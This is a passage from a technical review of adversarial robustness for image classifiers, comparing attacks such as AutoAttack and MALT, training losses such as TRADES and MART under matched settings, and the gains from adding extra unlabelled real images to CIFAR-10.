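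BPDA avoids the zero gradients. The attacker runs the network with the operation in place but computes gradients as if the operation were a smoother function, such as one that leaves every value unchanged. RobustBench lists Auto-PGD results with this substitution for both MeanSparse models. In the table, "original network" means the network before the developers added their new component.

| Entry | Original network | AutoAttack | Best known |
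|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on Peng and colleagues' network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on Rebuffi and colleagues' network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three rows, the apparent gain disappeared and the modified network had lower robust accuracy than the original. MeanSparse therefore adds nothing to the CIFAR-10 record. Amini and colleagues also reported gains on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Because those gains come from the same operation, they should count only if they hold up under the same attack.

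A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically in many small steps. Gradients can vanish or explode over that many steps, which probably explains the score of 71.28%. Perturbations computed on Rebuffi and colleagues' network also worked on the modified one, so the evaluators did not have to repair the gradients. Transferred perturbations are usually weak, but Tramèr and colleagues had noted that they can be strong when the attacker has a nearly identical network that is easier to attack.

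### A better choice of target classes

Newer attacks have lowered the claimed robustness of conventional networks by much less. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) examines how AutoAttack chooses which incorrect classes to target. AutoAttack takes the nine with the highest scores, out of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet, but a class with a high score is not always the easiest to make the network predict.

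MALT keeps Auto-PGD as the attack and ranks the classes differently. If ℓ is the predicted class and N<sub>j</sub>(x) the network's score for class j, it computes

$$\frac{N_\ell(x) - N_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla N_\ell(x) - \nabla N_j(x) \rVert}$$

for the 100 highest-scoring classes and attacks the nine with the smallest values. The numerator is the gap that the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap can shrink as the image changes. For a linear classifier this ratio is exactly the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches class j. Melamed and colleagues found that robust networks are close enough to linear over such short distances for the ranking to be useful. On one ImageNet image that AutoAttack had failed to alter successfully, MALT succeeded by aiming at the class with only the 52nd-highest score.

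MALT barely lowered the scores. On five ImageNet models it reduced robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three images out of 5,000. The strongest model fell from 59.90% to 59.84%. On four CIFAR-100 models the reduction was between zero and 0.07 points, and the strongest model classified one fewer test image correctly. MALT's main advantage is speed, since it needs about 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for the full AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10, where a better choice of targets could hardly lower the scores because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes.

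## Do newer loss functions beat plain PGD training under matched settings?

In experiments that change only the loss function, TRADES scores about one point higher than plain PGD training. The TRADES network is 9.04 points above the 2017 baseline on the CIFAR-10 list, but the rest of that gap came from other details of training, probably mostly from when each group stopped training.

### What the new losses are meant to fix

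Plain PGD training minimises the cross-entropy −log p<sub>y</sub>(x+δ), where p<sub>y</sub>(x+δ) is the probability that the network gives the correct class y on the attacked image. This loss doesn't distinguish an image that the network gets wrong anyway from one that it gets wrong only under attack. TRADES separates the two errors:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

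The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> log(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>), which is zero when two sets of class probabilities, p and q, are equal and grows as they move apart. This term penalises the network whenever an attack changes its prediction, regardless of the correct label. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and a higher value usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

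Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 80% on the clean image and 50% on the attacked image. The plain PGD loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The TRADES loss adds a clean term of 0.22 to the divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.19 before weighting. With β = 6, the divergence contributes 1.16 and the total is 1.38. TRADES also trains on a different attack, searching for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, while plain PGD training searches for the one that raises the cross-entropy most.

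MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). Its starting point is that TRADES gives the same weight to the penalty on every image, including those that the network already gets wrong. With x′ for the attacked image, the MART loss is:

$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

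The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class on the attacked image and lower that of the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p<sub>y</sub>(x) concentrates the penalty on difficult images. It is 0.2 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 80%, and 0.8 when that probability is 20%.

Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, changed the KL penalty itself. Let z and z′ be the logits for the clean and attacked images, and let a bar mark a quantity that the gradient computation treats as a constant. The penalty then has the same gradient as this sum when the weights a and b are both 1:

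$$\frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k} \bar p_j\,\bar p_k \Big[(z_j - z_k) - (\bar z'_j - \bar z'_k)\Big]^2 \;-\; b\sum_j \bar p_j \log p'_j$$

The squared term moves the clean logits towards the attacked ones, and the other term moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one. Cui and colleagues let the squared term adjust both sets of logits. They also replaced its weights p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>k</sub>, which depend on the prediction for a single image, with averages over all images of the class, so that a single bad prediction has less influence on the penalty.

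### What a matched comparison holds fixed

Isolating the effect of the loss function requires training both models with the same architecture, images, ε and schedule, and choosing their final weights by the same rule. Both models must also be tested with the same attack at the same ε. A difference in any of these can easily change robust accuracy more than the loss function does.

The choice of which saved weights to use has the largest effect. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training. The paper's plain PGD network reached 56.8% against a 10-step PGD attack soon after the first cut in the learning rate, but only 48.6% at the end of training. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6%, and Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on weights saved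 before training ended. When they reran TRADES, it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

| Network under 10-step PGD | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, rerun | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The published TRADES result appears to be 8.0 points better than plain PGD training when compared with the final PGD network. Under the same stopping rule, TRADES is 0.9 points behind when both methods are measured at their best checkpoints and 0.8 points ahead when both are measured at the end of training. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

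That conclusion goes slightly too far. They picked the best checkpoints on the test set, which inflates both methods' scores, and a 10-step attack is too weak to settle a one-point difference. Under AutoAttack, their network scores 53.42% and TRADES scores 53.08%, but theirs is a WRN-34-20 with about four times as many parameters as the WRN-34-10 that TRADES used, so plain PGD training needed a larger network to match TRADES.

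The training schedule also affects robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with plain PGD training and got an average robust accuracy of 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Robust accuracy fell to 47.49% when they lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve instead of in two steps, and to 47.25% when they trained for 50 epochs instead of 200. Each drop is about three times the advantage they found for TRADES.

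A small difference in ε can account for a method's lead on RobustBench. Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training, which gives some training images more weight than others, scores 59.64%. This is 0.11 points more than Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture and also used extra real images. But its ε is 0.031, while theirs is 8/255 (about 0.0314). If robust accuracy falls roughly evenly as ε grows from zero to 8/255, the smaller ε would add about 0.35 points, three times the reported lead. The same problem affects the rows around TRADES, where five methods score between 53.08% and 53.57%. Three of them use the smaller ε, so their order is weak evidence of which loss is best.

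### TRADES and MART against the same baseline

Gowal and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They kept the network, schedule and training ε fixed and saved the weights that did best under a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images. The final test used two of AutoAttack's attacks with extra restarts, followed by MultiTargeted. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra real images.

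In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a small module that rescales a network's internal values. For baselines without the module, they trained two networks with each loss for 100 epochs, using the same 10-step training attack. One of their datasets, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

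| Experiment | Plain PGD | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 51.91% | 51.93% |
| The same with extra real images | 58.41% | 59.45% | 58.25% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 46.98% | 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 48.18% | 49.33% | 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 23.05% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 23.70% | 25.51% | 23.96% |
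| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 14.80% | 16.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 18.79% | 18.20% | 19.31% |

In the first experiment, TRADES beats plain PGD training by 1.11 points without extra images and 1.04 with them. The comparison slightly favours TRADES, because its score comes from whichever of two runs did better on the held-out images, while the plain PGD score is an average of ten runs. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, picking the better of two runs should add about 0.1 points at most. The remaining gain is about four times the standard deviation, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

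These results also explain most of the nine-point difference between the two leaderboard entries. Gowal and colleagues used the same loss as the 2017 baseline and a smaller network, yet scored 6.76 points higher. The original TRADES network scored only 2.28 points higher than their plain PGD network, and it had the advantage of more layers and a slightly smaller ε.

For the larger network on CIFAR-10, the results from Gonçalves and colleagues agree, with TRADES gaining 1.15 points. The 2.70-point gain on ResNet-18 is harder to trust because their plain PGD baselines are weak. Their WRN-34-10 baseline scores 2.62 points lower than the smaller WRN-28-10 above. If a baseline lost accuracy to robust overfitting, either new loss would look better than it is.

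MART is less consistent. It matches TRADES in the first experiment but falls slightly below plain PGD training when extra images are added. It also compares better with other methods under weak attacks than under strong ones. On ResNet-18 it beats TRADES by 0.53 points under 20-step PGD but trails it by 1.10 points under AutoAttack. The largest drop was in a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra images, which scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their full set of attacks. They interpreted the drop as a moderate form of gradient masking. The 20-step PGD score alone would have looked like a record in 2020, although the network was more than five points below the best one from the same paper.

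On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES scores lower than plain PGD training with both networks. The result may depend on β or the number of classes, since a setting that works for ten classes may not work for 200. This is a reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 gain holds on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Better loss or different trade-off?

TRADES raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, switching from plain PGD training to TRADES lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74% without extra images and from 90.93% to 88.36% with them. The first drop is uncertain because the clean accuracy of plain PGD training varied by 1.20 points between runs, but the second is about ten times the variation between runs with extra images.

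Plain PGD training can also trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy if the training attack has a larger budget than the test attack. Gowal and colleagues trained with ε = 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255 as before. Without extra images, robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, 0.10 points below TRADES, and clean accuracy was 83.60%, 0.86 points above TRADES. On these figures, the TRADES loss has no clear advantage over raising the training ε. With extra images, the larger budget gave 58.77% robust accuracy, 0.68 points below TRADES, while clean accuracy was 1.03 points above it.

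Another experiment in the same paper varies the loss and the training attack independently. Each can use either cross-entropy or the KL divergence, giving four combinations. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Training loss | Training attack maximises | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | cross-entropy | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
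| Plain PGD | KL divergence | 88.21% / 48.53% | 91.86% / 56.89% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01% / 52.76% | 89.12% / 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |

When both methods train with the cross-entropy attack, the TRADES loss raises robust accuracy over plain PGD training by 1.96 points without extra images and 0.57 points with them, so the benefit comes from the loss. Compared with the cross-entropy attack, the usual TRADES attack lowers robust accuracy by 0.85 points when the network trains only on CIFAR-10 and raises it by 0.47 points with extra images. These two differences are small and come from single selected runs, so they are weak grounds for preferring either attack.

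Gowal and colleagues also tried a training attack that maximises the margin loss, which is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Attackers often use this loss because it works well in tests, but it backfired in training. A plain PGD network trained this way with extra images scored 61.53% against a 40-step attack using the margin loss, but 55.18% against the stronger set of attacks. The network had become more robust to the kind of attack it trained on than to others.

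### The case for newer losses

A loss can also be useful if it raises clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy about the same. RobustBench allows a rough check because several rows share a network and a training set of CIFAR-10 plus one million generated images. The first row for each network below is from Rebuffi and colleagues. The others are from two papers with training objectives redesigned to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022).

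| Network | Paper | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Helper-based training | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | Helper-based training | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| WRN-28-10 | Proper definition | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.54% | 64.20% |
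| WRN-70-16 | Proper definition | 89.01% | 63.35% |

Clean accuracy rises in every comparison, by 0.47 to 3.33 points. Robust accuracy rises by less than half a point on the two smaller networks and falls by 0.85 points on the largest. The leaderboard doesn't show the schedule or the rule for choosing the weights, so other changes may explain part of these differences. Still, the fairly consistent pattern suggests that a redesigned loss function helps clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

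The decoupled KL loss can also be judged from two nearly matched networks. Cui and colleagues, who used this loss, and Wang and colleagues each have a WRN-28-10 on the list, trained with 20 million generated images. Cui and colleagues' network has 67.73% robust and 92.16% clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' has 67.31% and 92.44%. The network with the newer loss is ahead by 0.42 points under attack, or 42 test images, and behind by 0.28 points on clean images. The gain would be small even if the loss caused all of it, and with only one pair of networks, it could be due to chance.

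Without extra images, Cui and colleagues' WRN-34-10 scores 57.09%, four points more than the original TRADES network of the same size. But *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* had already reached 56.17% with that architecture in 2020 by perturbing the weights during training. Most of the four-point gain therefore didn't require the decoupled loss.

Developers of record networks have still kept using TRADES. Gowal and colleagues describe it as a core component of Carmon and colleagues' method, and used it for their own record networks of October 2020. Wu and colleagues also used it for their vision transformer. TRADES is a sensible choice if the aim is the highest robust score, because a one-point gain can decide a record. But the networks and training data changed too, so its use in those records doesn't show that it caused them.

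### What a benchmark of fast methods adds

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) compared a different group of methods, known as fast adversarial training. These are designed to avoid the heavy computation of PGD by computing each training attack in a single step or by reusing gradients. The conditions were unusually strict, with every method training the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and no outside data. Pan and Yao chose the final weights by 10-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and averaged the results of three runs.

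| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 s |
| Plain PGD, listed without averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| One-step training, no safeguards | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

NuAT adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions around an image, similar to TRADES. LIET removes label information during training, and GAT uses guided adversarial examples to smooth the loss. Weight averaging means testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the final weights. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, but they report results for plain PGD training both with and without it.

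Fifteen of the nineteen fast methods beat plain PGD training without averaging, but none beats PGD training that uses averaging. Pan and Yao claim that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they surpass it only when it doesn't use averaging. The best fast methods come within about half a point of PGD training with averaging and take roughly 40% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead of PGD training with averaging, which is within the variation between runs.

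Only some of the benchmark's findings carry over to multi-step training. One-step training can suddenly collapse, with robust accuracy falling almost to zero, and many of the extra penalties exist to prevent that. Plain PGD training rarely needs this protection, so a penalty that helps a one-step method may add nothing to it. The benchmark also leaves out TRADES, MART and the decoupled KL loss, and it applies heavy label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. The size of the baseline effect does carry over. The two plain PGD rows differ by 6.16 points, several times the gain from any loss in the matched CIFAR-10 experiments.

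### When TRADES masks gradients

The KL penalty in TRADES compares the model's predictions on clean and attacked inputs and ignores the correct label. Logit pairing, an older defence that also pulled these outputs together, failed because it made gradients misleading. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES can fail in the same way.

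They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked network scores more than four points higher than the normal one under PGD, but only about half as high under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack exposes the problem because it succeeds on far more images than PGD does. Developers often choose their final weights by PGD accuracy, which here would lead them to pick the less robust network, and its clean accuracy would seem to support that choice.

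Li and colleagues traced the failure to the training attack and the penalty working against each other. The attack follows gradients to push the two predictions apart, while the network learns to keep them together. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by making its loss surface so jagged that the gradients no longer lead to harmful perturbations. In the run they examined most closely, the gradient of the KL term jumped at epoch 102, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, a sign that the attack had stopped working.

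They detected the change with a measure of how close an attack is to a point where it can make no further progress:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

Here x<sup>0</sup> is the original image, x<sup>k</sup> the image after k attack steps, and g the gradient of the loss at x<sup>k</sup>. The first term is the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for any perturbation within the budget, and the second is the increase it predicts for the current perturbation. The value is near zero when the attack has converged and high when the gradient still points toward a different perturbation after the last step, as it does on a jagged loss surface.

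The failures depend strongly on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its robust accuracy was at least 8 points lower under Square Attack than under 10-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, masking occurred in all ten runs with β = 1, seven of ten with β = 3, and none with β = 6. With β = 3, smaller batches raised the count to ten of ten and larger ones lowered it to zero. Reducing the learning rate during training prevented masking at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where all three runs were still masked.

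CIFAR-10 is much less affected. Only one of six runs failed with β = 1, and none did with β = 3 or β = 6. The TRADES network on the leaderboard also shows no sign of severe masking, since the full AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only 2.20 points more than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did. The one-point gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of masking, especially as it was measured with attacks stronger than plain PGD.

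Li and colleagues also found a fix for the failed runs that takes little computation. When the measure above passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which moved the network out of the jagged region. Average AutoAttack accuracy for the affected seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, which only restored TRADES to about the 20.09% it reached in normal runs.

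### The gain from the loss alone

On CIFAR-10, switching from plain PGD training to TRADES raises robust accuracy by about one point, and probably by between half a point and two. This estimate rests mainly on the two comparisons by Gowal and colleagues, which agree closely and had the strongest baselines. It applies when both methods use the same data and stop at their best checkpoint. The gain usually comes with a loss of about two points in clean accuracy. Without extra images, a larger training ε gives plain PGD training almost the same benefit. Gains of three points or more are reason to suspect that the baseline trained for too long or that the test attack was weak.

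The best available estimate is that the decoupled KL loss adds a further 0.4 points, though a gain of zero is also plausible. MART does not reliably beat TRADES. The estimate is less certain on datasets with more classes, since TRADES gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 but lost between 0.6 and 1.6 points on Tiny ImageNet.

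## How much did extra real images add?

Adding half a million or more real photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raises robust accuracy by seven to nine points when the network and loss stay the same. No change of loss has raised it nearly as much. In ordinary training, the same kind of photographs raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used plain PGD training on a wide network until it classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. They suspected that 50,000 images are enough to learn the ten classes but not to learn them robustly, and they proved in a much simpler setting that robust learning can require more data than standard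 learning.

In their Gaussian model there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an "image" is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here θ* is the pattern that separates the classes, z is random noise and c is a small constant. A typical entry of θ* has size 1, so when d is large each number is mostly noise. Even so, a single labelled image is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. For a fixed ε of up to 1/4, the number of images n needed for robustness lies within these limits, where a and b are constants:

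$$\frac{a}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; b$$

Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing. The gap between clean and robust learning therefore grows roughly with the square root of d.

An example shows where the gap comes from. Let d be 10,000, every entry of θ* be 1, and σ be 5. The classifier multiplies each number in a new image by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign. If the weights come from one training image, each is 1 plus noise of about 5. The noise mostly cancels in the sum, so a new image from the positive class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,550, and the sign is almost always right. But if an attacker moves every number by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the noise adds up instead of canceling. This lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to make a typical score negative. Averaging 25 training images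 cuts the noise in the weights to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900, and the sign is still almost always right.

The theorem assumes the data are two clouds of Gaussian noise, so it can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. A second model from the same paper shows how much the number of images needed depends on the data. Every number in this model's data is either +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more images to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes the perturbation. Schmidt and colleagues thought this model resembled MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, on which adversarial training already gave about 90% robust accuracy.

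Theory also doesn't guarantee that more data will close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that more data can widen this gap for simple models, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where more data makes a robust model less accurate on clean inputs. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether extra photographs would help on CIFAR-10.

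### Half a million images without human labels

Most of the benefit of extra real images did not depend on labelling them by hand, which is expensive. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error much as TRADES does, into mistakes on clean images and predictions that change under attack, and only the first part needs labels.

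*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to train the network that set the May 2019 record. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million 32 × 32 pixel pictures that its creators gathered by typing keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection, so the remaining pictures have the same origin and format, though most don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

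To find useful extra images, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else. They used a million random Tiny Images whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10 as examples for the eleventh output. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently, for a total of 500,000.

A second classifier, trained normally on CIFAR-10 alone and 96.0% accurate on its test set, then labeled every picture. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels. Finally, Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 from scratch with the TRADES loss, using 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 of the new ones in each batch.

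The network trained with the extra images reached 62.5% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack tested. The same architecture reached 54.1% when trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone and stopped at its best point. The extra images also prevented robust overfitting over the length of training used. Ordinary training on the enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently had the same idea in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Starting from only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, they gained 21.7 points of robust accuracy by adding unlabelled ones, over 95% of what the same number of labelled images would have added. They also trained on Tiny Images, filtered by keyword and with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and beat the previous best result by 4 points. Carmon and colleagues tested both groups' networks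 with the same PGD attack and found that the best results were within about a point of each other. The two groups used different losses, network sizes and filters, so the gain probably doesn't depend on a detail of either method.

### Pre-training on ImageNet

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used outside images differently, running adversarial training on ImageNet first and then adapting the network to CIFAR-10. They claimed to improve on the previous best by about 10 points. Their leaderboard score of 54.92%, which is 10.88 points above the 2017 baseline, seems to support this.

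But that baseline was weak. Pre-training scores about four points higher than the early-stopped plain PGD networks of Gowal and colleagues, which reach about 51% without outside images. That gain is roughly half as large as the gain from mixing in Tiny Images. One plausible reason is that most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have little to do with CIFAR-10's ten. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because the two approaches differ in both images and method.

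### The gain with the network held fixed

The clearest measurement comes from two networks that Gowal and colleagues trained for their October 2020 paper. Both are WRN-70-16s trained with the TRADES loss, the same activation function and weight averaging. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra images has 65.87%, a difference of 8.73 points. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images, also rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

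The two runs also differed in other ways. The run with extra images lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve, while the other lowered it in steps. Gowal and colleagues estimated that the smooth curve added 0.24 points for this network with extra images. The run on CIFAR-10 alone used batches of 512 images, while they usually used 1,024 with extra images. They had also made their own new selection of extra images from Tiny Images. With the 500,000 images Carmon and colleagues had chosen, the score was 65.06%, which leaves a gain of 7.92 points.

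Their experiments on the smaller WRN-28-10 help check how much such differences matter. In the table, an epoch means 50,000 training images processed, whether from CIFAR-10 or Tiny Images. All rows except the second use plain PGD training.

| WRN-28-10 runs compared | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings for each | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| Usual settings, TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
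| Both trained for 100 epochs | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.31 |
| Both trained for 200 epochs | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.57 |
| Both trained for 400 epochs | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.25 |
| Both with batches of 128 | 50.80% | 56.71% | 5.91 |
| Both with batches of 1,024 | 50.60% | 58.41% | 7.81 |

The gain depends most on training length. A network with eleven times as many images needs longer to learn from them, and at 100 epochs it shows less than half of the gain. At 800 epochs its score drops to 56.98%, so training for too long still lowers the score even with extra images. Using the same settings for both runs puts one of them at a disadvantage, so it is fairer to give each the settings that suit it. The extra images then add about 7.5 points for the small network and 8 to 9 for the large one. The variation between runs is far too small to explain these gains.

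Carmon and colleagues' network scores 6.45 points higher than TRADES on the leaderboard. The extra images contributed slightly more than that, because the network was also smaller than the TRADES one. In the next large increase, to 65.87%, selecting better images added only 0.81 points.

### Overlap with the test set

Because CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, careless selection of extra images from that collection could have put test images into the training set. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within a set distance of a test image, equivalent to an average difference of about 36 levels out of 255 per pixel value. They checked by eye that pictures beyond this threshold were clearly different. The filter left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million pictures. It removed 13.5 million, more than a thousand for each test image, so a great many of them must have been merely similar to test images.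 Gowal and colleagues also removed duplicates of test images before making their selection.

Pixel distance is a crude test that could miss a cropped or shifted copy. Such a copy could teach the network to be stable around the original image, though it would not reveal the correct label, since the labelling classifier had learned only from the training set. Carmon and colleagues also used the test set to decide when to stop training their selection classifier. Neither problem looks large enough to explain the eight-point gain. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the extra pictures are part of the official release, and robust accuracy rose even more, from 75.3% to 86.0% at a budget of 4/255.

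### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In mid-2020 the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive labels and pictures, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Carmon and colleagues had already published the 500,000 pictures they had selected from it, and the record networks of October 2020 and March 2021 still relied on images from the collection. But a group without a copy could no longer make a larger or cleaner selection, or check an existing one against the source. Later record networks used generated images instead, probably in part because of the withdrawal and in part because generated images eventually gave higher scores.

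### Wrong labels and the mix in each batch

Many of the images that Carmon and colleagues selected as frogs and deer show neither. They estimated that 90 to 95% of the whole set was relevant, and tested the effect of lower percentages by replacing some images with random Tiny Images. With 80% relevant images, the gain in robust accuracy was close to the full gain, and with 50% it was still noticeable. With no relevant images, the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy was no lower than when training on CIFAR-10 alone.

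Errors in the pseudo-labels do little harm. On SVHN, replacing them with the true labels raised robust accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, when the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels was trained on just 8,000 labelled images, the final network still matched the best one trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. That result slightly overstates how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier that selected the extra images had still used every label.

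Training on roughly correct pseudo-labels added six points of robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues, although stability may need no labels in theory. They reached 56.5% when they used the extra images only to penalise predictions that change under attack, and 62.5% when they also trained on the pseudo-labels. Gowal and colleagues tried to allow for wrong pseudo-labels by making them less certain, but every setting they tried lowered the score slightly.

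The share of extra images in each batch has a larger effect. These are Gowal and colleagues' results for a WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training and Carmon and colleagues' pictures:

| Extra images in each batch | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.80% |
| 10% | 51.79% |
| 30% | 56.58% |
| 50% | 58.41% |
| 70% | 59.36% |
| 90% | 58.06% |

With an even split between CIFAR-10 and extra images, the network trains on each CIFAR-10 image ten times as often as on each extra one. Raising the share of extra images to 70% cuts that ratio to about four and adds 0.95 points of robust accuracy. Above 70%, the more reliable CIFAR-10 images appear too rarely.

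The number of extra pictures that seems useful also depends on the share. When Gowal and colleagues increased their selection from 200,000 to 500,000 pictures, robust accuracy rose from 57.29% to 59.12%, but with a million it was 58.89%. They attributed the small drop to quality, since the selection classifier was less sure about each further picture. However, those runs all used an even split, and a 70% share added 1.32 points with the million pictures. Tiny Images was running out of relevant photographs at about this size, but the network could probably have used more.

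## Why do generated images help, and by how much?

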